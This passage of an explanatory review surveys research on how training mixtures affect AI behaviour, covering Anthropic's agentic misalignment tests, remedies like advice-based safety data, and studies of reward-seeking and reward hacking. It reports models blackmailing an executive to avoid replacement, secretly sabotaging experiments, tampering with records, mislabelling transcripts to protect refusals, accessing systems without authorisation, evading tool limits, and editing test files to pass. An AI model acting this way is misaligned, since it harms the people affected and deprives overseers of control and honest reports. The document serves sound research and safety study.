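The 2.5% in OpenAI's account is Nerdy's share of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI hasn't published Nerdy's share of the training mixture, which could have been larger or smaller. A personality that few people used changed what the model wrote for everyone else. A developer who prioritized which rewards to check by the number of users they served would have ranked this one near the bottom.

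Another OpenAI study directly measured the effect of a small share of training, which in this case was beneficial. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning mixture with health conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health than a model trained on the usual mixture for the same amount of computing time. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points.

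The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. In a related experiment, conversations from many fields again made up 5% of the training mixture, and rewarding beneficial traits significantly improved results on 7 of 10 tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, results didn't improve significantly on any of the 10. Two mixtures with the same share of each task can therefore have very different effects, depending on what the grader rewards in 5% of the data.

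### What might have spread inside the model

The spread of goblins to other personalities is evidence against the strictest version of the habits explanation, in which each habit stays tied to the context where training rewarded it. But it is only weak evidence for internal reward aggregation, because the model could have become more likely to write "goblin" in any context.

OpenAI didn't identify what had changed inside its models. Zhao and colleagues looked for an equivalent change in their small models by restoring parts of the network's internal activity to what it had been before training. Where the goblin habit had stayed with one prompt, restoring the activity at the system prompt removed much of it. Where the habit had spread, it worked better to restore the activity at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, which is the same in every conversation. This suggests that habits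 spread when training changes something the model uses under every prompt, but it doesn't show whether a scale for comparing rewards is part of what changes.

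## Claude 4: safety training in chat, behaviour as an agent

Claude 4, Anthropic's leading family of models in mid-2025, learned good behaviour in chat that didn't reliably carry over when the models worked as agents. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by reading files or sending email, often without a person approving each step. OpenAI had the opposite problem with the goblins, which spread to conversations where it hadn't meant to reward them.

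### The agentic misalignment tests

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model is "Alex", an agent that handles a company's email and whose goal is to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and is about to replace it with a system that has different goals. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model independently and deliberately chooses a harmful action, such as blackmailing Kyle.

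The researchers closed off the harmless alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors held the same views. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of 100 attempts, GPT-4.1 in 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals alone could lead to harmful behaviour. When the scenario contained neither, no model misbehaved.

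The 96% blackmail rate comes from one prompt, which the researchers designed to make blackmail look like the only way to succeed, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude would harm anyone in ordinary use. Anthropic knew of no real cases. But Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which counts against the idea that it misbehaved only because it thought the scenario was a test.

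### Anthropic's explanation

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published an account of what had gone wrong. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- **Faulty safety rewards.** Training meant to make Claude harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- **Spillover from other training.** Training for skills such as coding had generalised badly.
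- **Missing coverage.** Safety training had left out situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

They now think gaps in its safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was ordinary chat without tools. Its pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about AI systems that behave badly. On this account, the model treated the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

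Two experiments support the idea that the model was falling back on pretraining. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although the rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude. Safety training seems to have shaped the Claude character more than other characters the model could play. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, followed by a general set of chats. It misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests.

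To test the rival explanations, Anthropic put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. If the safety rewards had been encouraging misalignment, it should have increased, but it decreased, even in a baseline version with no special preparation. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, adds that the decrease was slight and levelled off early, as one would expect if the safety training was harmless but didn't cover this kind of situation.

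This is good evidence against faulty safety rewards as the cause, at least for the tasks in that run. It is weaker evidence against spillover, because the run concentrated on harmlessness and left out most of the training that could have spilled over. A more direct test would compare full training runs with and without the coding and tool-use tasks. Kutasov and colleagues point out that better safety data reduced the problem, but this doesn't prove that a lack of such data caused it, because good enough data might have outweighed a bad influence from elsewhere.

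Spillover is the explanation closest to internal reward aggregation. A model rewarded for completing tasks and, separately, for being harmless might have learned to trade one against the other, at a rate that led to bad behaviour in the office scenarios. Some of the models' written reasoning looks like such a trade-off. One model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" but went ahead because the stakes for its goal were high. If Anthropic's explanation is right, though, the model was imitating characters from pretraining text, and the blackmail is weak evidence of how it weighs its rewards.

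### A coverage gap that a change in use exposed

The Claude 4 models could use tools, so their training as a whole had included tool use. But almost none of the training combined tool use with a decision about harm. Unlike in Waterbirds, where the rare images could be given more weight, there were almost no examples of this combination to reweight.

That makes this mainly a coverage gap rather than a mixture shift. Nobody could have calculated from Claude's behaviour in chat how often it would resort to blackmail as an agent. Finding out required building scenarios to test it. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and those assessments revealed the problem.

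The mix of tasks still matters, because it determines how often the gap in safety training affects users. Kutasov and colleagues say that chat-based safety data had been sufficient while people used the models mostly for chat. Use then shifted towards agents, but the safety data didn't change to match. Suppose a model does something harmful in 0.01% of chats and 1% of agent tasks. If agent tasks grow from 2% to 50% of its work, the overall rate of harm rises from about 0.03% to 0.5%, without any change in the model.

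Developers are also quickly adding new kinds of skill-teaching tasks to the training mixture. Kutasov and colleagues warn that standard safety data may generalise less well than before, because the model is learning to act in more and more settings that the data don't cover.

### Training on near copies of the test

The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training Claude on similar scenarios. They had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected Sonnet 4's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it declined the unethical option, and used these for supervised training. The average rate of misalignment across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%.

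Choosing the responses with the reward model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well. The researchers believe that this reward model, much like Claude, judged behaviour in these scenarios poorly. If so, adding agent scenarios to Claude 4's training wouldn't have been enough, because the reward model would have misjudged the responses.

Improving the reasons in the responses helped much more. When generating responses, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these before training. The AI declined the unethical option with or without the instructions, but they made it more likely to discuss its values. In one example, it noted that changing performance data would falsify records and planned to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of such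 responses reduced misalignment to about 3%. The pattern was similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement.

### Advice for people with dilemmas

The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. It consists of chats in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs and suggests ways to respond faster, but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Claude has no tools in these conversations and nothing of its own at stake.

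| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Average misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near copies of the test, unethical option declined | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Near copies, with ethical reasoning, larger set | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

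The advice dataset matched the best result from the near copies with about one twenty-eighth of the data. Its quality depended mostly on having Claude rewrite its draft answers while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, training on the chats about dilemmas left misalignment at 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

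Anthropic also tested the two approaches with an automated assessment in which one model tests another in a wide range of situations. Training on near copies lowered the scores for blackmail and sabotage but didn't reduce misaligned behaviour on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near copies of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on near copies. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training on near copies also makes the test unreliable as a warning, since a low score may no longer mean that the model behaves well elsewhere. OpenAI had a similar problem when it judged GPT-4o partly by the user ratings it had trained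 the model to earn.

Kutasov and colleagues think that training on advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning, which applies in many settings, whereas training on near copies of the test mostly teaches the model which action to avoid. That is plausible, but the advice answers had also gone through the rewriting step, which made a large difference in the experiments. To find out whether being unlike the test helps by itself, researchers would have to rewrite the near copies in the same way and compare the results. The experiments do show that safety data can work without resembling the situation where a developer wants better behaviour.

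The transfer from advice to action is hard to explain if Claude has only separate habits for separate contexts, because the training chats gave it no practice at behaving well as an agent. But a broad change in the character the model plays would produce the same transfer, whether or not the model weighs rewards internally.

### Changing expectations with documents and stories

Because Claude may have been falling back on what it had read about AI, Anthropic also tried giving a model different text about AI to learn from. The researchers generated blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed the constitution, and mixed in stories about well-behaved AIs. They trained the model to predict this text, as in pretraining, and then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large set that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65%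 to 19%. The starting rate is much higher than the 22% in the table because it covers only blackmail and comes from a model with less safety training.

Blackmail kept declining as the researchers added more documents, up to 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried. When they rewrote the documents as questions and answers in chat, the model learned the facts about the constitution less well. They suspect this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, while chat mostly teaches them how to use what they know.

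In one set of about 12,000 stories, AI characters showed what the researchers call good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and coping with criticism. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of the stories were about ordinary, if challenging, conversations. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

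The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach them to recite it. But the models' answers still differed depending on whether the researchers asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think. This difference persisted in Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model still doesn't fully identify with the Claude character.

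These gains survived reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Versions of the small model that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout. Early values also lasted in Brown and Young's maze agents, where nothing in later training opposed them. However, harmlessness tasks are an easy test of persistence because they train the model toward the same behaviour as the documents. Long training that rewards only success at coding could erode these gains more.

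### Tools that nobody needed

The simplest experiment changed the setting of the safety training and kept the requests the same. The original reinforcement learning tasks covered many topics, but most were harmful requests in a plain chat with little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool descriptions to some of these tasks and wrote more varied and complex system prompts. The tools were never useful, and every conversation included a human user.

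Mixing in these altered tasks made the model improve faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The researchers call the reduction in misalignment substantial in their introduction, but in their detailed results they report a "small but significant improvement" in the rate of progress. They added the tools and the new system prompts together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

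If harmlessness training nearly always takes place in plain chat, a model may learn to treat plain chat as part of the cue for being careful, much as the Waterbirds networks relied on the background. Adding unused tools is like pasting the same bird onto a different background. Nobody has directly tested whether this happened in Claude.

### How much the perfect scores mean

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail in the test. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee safety outside the test's scenarios. They experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, can't fully explain why some of their methods work, and don't know whether other companies would get the same results. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its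 training tasks reward cheating.

The models may also recognise the test. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it chose not to report full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being evaluated. The company didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in similar real situations.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct check. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising an evaluation, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Sonnet 4's 79%, so recognising the test seems to account for only a small part of the improvement. Both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near copies of the scenario, which may have made it easier to recognise.

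### From text tools to the computer screen

The clearest evidence that a gap remained in 2026 comes from graphical computer use, in which a model looks at a screen and operates ordinary applications. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a small pilot in which an automated tester gave the model a computer with programs such as a word processor and a spreadsheet. The tester found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case, the model wrote detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in this setting.

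Opus 4.5 gave similar results, even though Anthropic had trained it with the methods from *Teaching Claude Why*. Those methods eliminated blackmail in the email scenarios but left a weakness in another format. The pilot was small and Anthropic didn't publish its rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Sonnet 4.6, released the same month, had the same weakness. Anthropic found that it cooperated with misuse more in graphical settings but also refused more harmless requests there, so it wasn't simply more permissive. It was also more likely than earlier models to work around obstacles without asking. When a user asked it to forward an email that didn't exist, it occasionally wrote one and sent it. A system prompt discouraging such behaviour easily reduced it, which hadn't been true of Opus 4.6.

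Later models improved unevenly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 on standard harmlessness tests. But when it acted as an agent without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared.

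A developer who looked only at the standard tests would have missed most of that decline. But Opus 5.5 also helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate, and it handled single harmful requests in chat slightly worse than Opus 5 did. A weaker tendency to refuse in every setting could explain all these results, without a separate problem with how it behaves as an agent.

### New failures in the summer of 2026

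Lynch and colleagues searched for other ways agents could go wrong. They wrote simulated deployments, adjusted them to bring out failures, and ran each of the main agent scenarios 20 times per model. In one, an AI company asks an agent to run an experiment that will remove another model's capacity for introspection. The agent has already objected in its messages. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a file with zeros and reporting success. Claude models never sabotaged it secretly, but they often blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2.

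In another scenario, a company founder asks an agent for help that amounts to hiding a payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Opus 4.6 in 8, Opus 4.8 in 1 and Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors from the founder's laptop, when the appropriate response was to stop helping.

Claude did worst when grading other models. The researchers showed it transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether that model had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be used for this instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. Giving it the option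 to decline the task reduced wrong labels under the first prompt to 16.7%.

These results are relevant to internal reward aggregation because the consequences changed while the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same. Opus 4.8 was evidently trading accuracy against something else it had learned to protect. But as with the maze agents, nobody varied the size of the rewards in training, so the results don't show whether this trade-off depends on the reward weights.

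They also aren't evidence of a gap between chat and agents, since the grading took a single reply and no tools. The same failure appeared when the researchers gave a similar grading task to an agent at the end of a long audit. Opus 4.6 mislabelled all 10 transcripts under the original prompt and none when the consequences were reversed.

In many of its failures in these scenarios, Claude acted on ethical objections without permission, whereas the blackmail in 2025 served the agent's assigned goal or its own survival. Training that emphasises ethical reasoning might encourage models to act on their objections in this way. But models from other companies also openly blocked the introspection experiment, including Kimi K2.6 in half its runs, so Anthropic's methods can't be the whole explanation. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, because 20 runs is a small sample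 and they had tailored the scenarios to some models more than others.

### Agents on real systems

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had also found unintended behaviour outside simulations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. These incidents are hard to compare with the blackmail tests, where the harm to Kyle was plain from the emails, because the prompts gave the models false information about their situation.

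Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases from October's review. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The cases Anthropic identified had minimal effects. A model without tools couldn't have taken these actions, so no test in plain chat would have revealed them.

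In the *System Card* (2026) for its newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the security incidents.

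## Whether training on many tasks teaches a model to pursue reward itself

Brown and Young's maze agents seemed to value several things, such as crosses and the colour red. In the extreme version of internal reward aggregation, a model has just one general aim, to do whatever the grader rewards, and it chooses actions by reasoning about what that will be. This is called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model wouldn't need a stored weighting of accuracy against politeness, because it could work out on each task which weighting the grader was likely to use.

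High scores alone don't show that a model pursues reward itself. A model can earn full reward on every training task without representing reward, for example by memorising a good action for each situation.

### What habits and a general aim predict

If only the proportions of familiar tasks change, a model with fixed weights should behave the same way on each task whether it has separate habits or one general aim. The two explanations predict different behavior when the tasks are unfamiliar or the model's beliefs about the grader change.

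A model with habits tied to contexts does whatever the nearest familiar cue triggers. Information about what the grader prefers shouldn't affect it unless that information is one of its cues. The model that answered as Alice, for example, refused questions because of a label. Barzdukas and colleagues also ran a version without artificial labels, using reading-comprehension questions for one task and science questions for the other. Training on either set again reduced accuracy on the other to zero.

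A model that pursues reward itself should cope with unfamiliar tasks as long as it can guess what earns reward. Changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour on many tasks at once. If it thinks nobody is grading, it can no longer choose what to do based on expected reward.

Varied training levels helped in CoinRun because running to the end no longer always earned the reward, but varied tasks may not stop a model from pursuing reward itself. No training task can give a model less reward for successfully pursuing reward. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader scores as well as a model that wants what its developers want when the grader is accurate, and better when the grader is wrong.

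### A toy model of training across environments

*Physics of RL*, an online essay from 2026, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. The argument is based on a simple mathematical model, not on measurements of language models.

The model divides attempts at a task into those where the AI reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. For each environment, meaning a training task with its own grader, there are three quantities:

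- **p** is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward.
- **s**, the reward-seeking skill, is the average reward of those attempts.
- **l**, the local skill, is the average reward of the other attempts, which rely on habits suited to that environment.

The expected reward is:

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

The skill gap, s − l, is the reward-seeking skill minus the local skill. If it is positive, reasoning about reward earns more reward, so training makes it more common. But each skill also improves with practice, at a speed that depends on its "learnability", and the model gets little practice at a kind of reasoning it rarely uses. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts ahead and the local skill is slow to catch up. It can also win without an initial advantage if its skill improves fast enough.

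Suppose, in an invented example, that p starts at 1%, s at 60% and l at 30%. The expected reward is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.303. Let p and l each follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, with training pushing each along its curve in proportion to its effect on expected reward:

push on p = p(1 − p)(s − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.003

push on l = (1 − p) × l(1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.208

The push on the local skill is 70 times as strong. If we assume for simplicity that s stays at 60%, p rises only from 1% to 1.01% by the time the local skill catches up and reasoning about reward no longer has an advantage.

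Transfer between environments can reverse this result. Suppose learning to reason about reward in one environment makes the model equally likely to do so in all the others, while local skills don't transfer at all. With 100 environments, the push on p is 100 times as strong, but each local skill improves only through practice in its own environment.

| Number of environments | Probability of reasoning about reward when local skills catch up |
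|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% |
| 50 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 125 | 50% |

With more than about 125 environments, reasoning about reward becomes the model's usual approach before the local skills catch up. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates the "critical diversity". If p starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the critical diversity in this example rises to about 1,220, so reasoning that starts out ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments to dominate. The essay finds a similar relationship, close to a straight line on log-log axes.

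The essay also simulates up to 10,000 varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. Greater diversity still favours reward-seeking, provided that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills do. If local skills transferred much better, adding environments could favour habits instead.

### Objections to the toy model

The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic: that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that the effects of transfer can be added together, and that the two skills develop separately. In practice, a model that becomes better at programming will probably write better code whatever its motive. The essay notes that if reward-seeking attempts also benefited from local skill, reward-seeking would win more easily.

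One reader objected that the model includes no penalty for the extra effort of reasoning about reward. If such reasoning works only when the AI also has the local skill, training might do better to keep improving that skill than to add the extra reasoning. But if reasoning about reward works everywhere, it could replace many skills that are hard to learn, and training should favour it however rare it is at first. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.1 per attempt would reduce the initial advantage from 0.3 to 0.2. Once both skills were perfect, the penalty would also push the AI away from reasoning about reward, whereas in the original model there is no push either way at that point.

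The same reader pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favour general skills for the same reason it might favour reward-seeking. Another reader suggested that a model might find the best strategies for a setting more easily if its aims were specific to that setting.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a model with only one task, so it can't test the claim about task diversity. It does show how two motives can compete when they earn the same reward. Training changes each motive in proportion to how often it occurs and how much better than average it scores. It strengthens a motive behind 20% of attempts twice as much as an equally successful one behind 10%, so the more common motive's lead grows. Two training runs can have identical reward curves and still produce models that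 behave differently in other situations, depending on which motive was more common at the start.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues developed such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor in deployment.

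This definition includes models that pursue reward either for its own sake or to protect some other goal. It also includes models that do so only in some settings, such as programming but not ordinary chat.

Simply telling a model what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. GPT-5.5 did the latter in one example and wrote the code that users preferred. The researchers instead changed models' beliefs through further training:

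1. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, which imply that the grader rewards one coding style. Generate a matching set which implies that another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
2. Train a copy of the model to predict the text of both sets.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

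One choice of style was between two ways of building a list in Python, a compact "list comprehension" and a longer "for-loop". The measure is:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents never describe an AI acting on these preferences, so the model has no such behaviour to imitate. The authorities' preferences must conflict because, in earlier trials with only one stated preference, models assumed the other authorities shared it.

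### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the o3 that the public used.

On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Results changed much less during training when the documents described conflicts among those three instead, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a promise, but results were mixed on two other tests that the researchers examined closely.

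In the promise test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. The documents for this test said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
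|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise less often than the early one when the model believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested only that case would have concluded that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

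To test the method on models whose aims they thought they knew, the researchers also trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy favoured. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users sided slightly with the grader, possibly because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its new aim less well. A change in the gap during training is therefore better evidence than its size in a single model.

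The grader gap also grew in two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained in settings that allowed reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task. The models learned to edit the files that tested their code. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

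These results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward. But the o3 evidence comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The models also sometimes failed to recall what they had learned from the documents. Most importantly for the diversity hypothesis, the researchers compared different amounts of training, not different numbers of environments, so their results are compatible with *Physics of RL* but don't test its central claim.

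### How hard it is to identify the motive

Models from the same o3 run also followed hints about reward in their prompts. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt suggests that a grader rewards even ones, and a checkpoint from late in the run answered 4.

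*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested variations of a similar setup. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any hint. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that a person would review its reasoning, and when it did, it often convinced itself that the threat of review was a bluff.

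One commenter on these results argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal wouldn't reveal its misbehaviour so openly, which suggests that this model just wanted reward on the current task. The post's author replied that a model with such a goal might correctly expect no serious consequences, and that the model's reasoning was too convoluted to settle the question. They also disagreed about how far later safety training had removed the tendency, since the released o3 sometimes behaved better because it recognised an alignment test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are about as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

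Looking inside the network could help show whether a model pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues describe work in which Anthropic suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. This changed the model's behaviour, mainly its style and presentation, and lowered its reward in training. The result is closer to direct evidence for an internal pursuit of reward than the maze agents' choices are, but it doesn't show that one aim governs everything the model does.

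### Whether exploits spread between tasks

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue reward itself, a model that learns to exploit one grader should also try to exploit others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found transfer between two very different behaviours. Training a model to exploit coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training for sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. But detectors transferred poorly between code cheating and the other exploits, scoring 0.55 to 0.62 where guessing scores 0.5. The model may therefore represent the exploits quite differently, even though training on one encourages the other.

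*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) trained models in four kinds of flawed environment. In one, the model could change its own score, and in another it could gain by overstating its confidence in its answers. The models often learned to exploit the flaws, and the exploits transferred to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved.

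Other experiments suggest that models learn particular tricks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit both the puzzle and the program that checked the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Several of the others learned to cheat after supervised training on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. In the toy model's terms, those examples raised the starting probability of cheating.

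The examples also affected how the models cheated. One model trained on them almost always disabled the checking program, whereas a model that discovered cheating on its own changed the puzzle's target number. Models that learned to cheat on the puzzle also cheated on other coding tasks.

Transfer also varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that the GPT-OSS models extended a learned tendency to cheat to other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. In the toy model, transfer is a fixed number, but developers would have to measure it for each model.

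### A test with more varied exploits

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, come closest to testing what varied training does. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a diverse set of coding environments with flawed graders, designed so that no single trick would work in all of them. The models still found some tricks that worked almost everywhere, such as replacing the test-running program with one that always reported success.

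Both models cheated more in new environments after this training, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" first. But the increase was uneven. In one unfamiliar environment, the models could have found and exploited a file containing the reward function. They rarely looked for it, though they did exploit it when they looked. A model with a strong general drive for reward should have searched more persistently.

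Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a wide set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They found almost no other harmful behaviour, such as sabotage or helping malicious users. They suggest that varied exploits may encourage strategies specific to each task, while a few repeated exploits might lead a model to see itself as a cheater in general. That would be nearly the opposite of what *Physics of RL* predicts. But they also say that their environments may not have been varied enough, or the training long enough, to produce a general aim.

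Their conclusion seems to conflict with that of Højmark and colleagues, who think Redwood's cheating models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. But the two tests measure different things. In the belief test, the documents had already taught the model the grader's preferences, so it only had to act on them, whereas in the unfamiliar environment it had to find out what was rewarded. A model could readily follow a preference it has been taught without putting much effort into discovering one. Yudelson and Ivanov's slight penalty for long answers may also have discouraged searching, in which case the drawback of searching that the commenter raised would matter in practice.

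### The trade-off in varied training

Measurements show that varied training makes it harder for a model to rely on a cue such as the position of a coin, and that varied safety data helped Claude behave better as an agent. The claim that variety also favours reward-seeking comes from a toy model, while the measurements on o3 show that reward-seeking can grow as training continues.

The same model could show both effects. It might become more reliable on ordinary tasks because it has fewer narrow habits, and also more sensitive to who it thinks is grading. A mixture shift could then change its behaviour even on tasks it could already do, because tasks that looked less like those in training might lead it to infer that a different grader, or no grader, was judging its work.

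*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment to test the effect of diversity. Researchers would make reasoning about reward slightly more common in a language model, measure its advantage and how well it transfers, and then train copies of the model on different numbers of environments. If the hypothesis is right, reward-seeking should need a smaller initial boost when there are more environments. The belief test could then show whether copies trained on more environments do what the grader favors more often, or only mention the grader more.
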